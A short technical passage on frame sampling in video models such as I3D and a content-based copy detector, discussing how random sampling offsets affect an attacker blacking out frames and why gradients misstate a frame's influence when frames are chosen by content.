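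A random starting point would also protect a sparse sampler better than it protects I3D. Suppose the copy-detection system randomly chose which of the 25 frames in each second to read, and kept to that position throughout the video. An attacker who blacked out one frame per second would have a 1 in 25 chance of hitting the right position, and would have to black out every frame to be certain. Against I3D, perturbing four consecutive frames in the clip is enough to cover every phase. For moderation, a random start would stop people from planning around the gaps, but a short segment at a random position would be just as likely to fall between samples as before.

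Gradients are also a less reliable measure of influence when a system chooses its frames by content. With a fixed grid, a skipped frame has a gradient of zero and changing it has no effect, as with frame 32 in I3D. In the content-based copy detector, a skipped frame also receives no gradient through the network, but turning it black can change which other frames the system reads. Measuring its influence requires altering the frame and rerunning the whole system, including the sampler.
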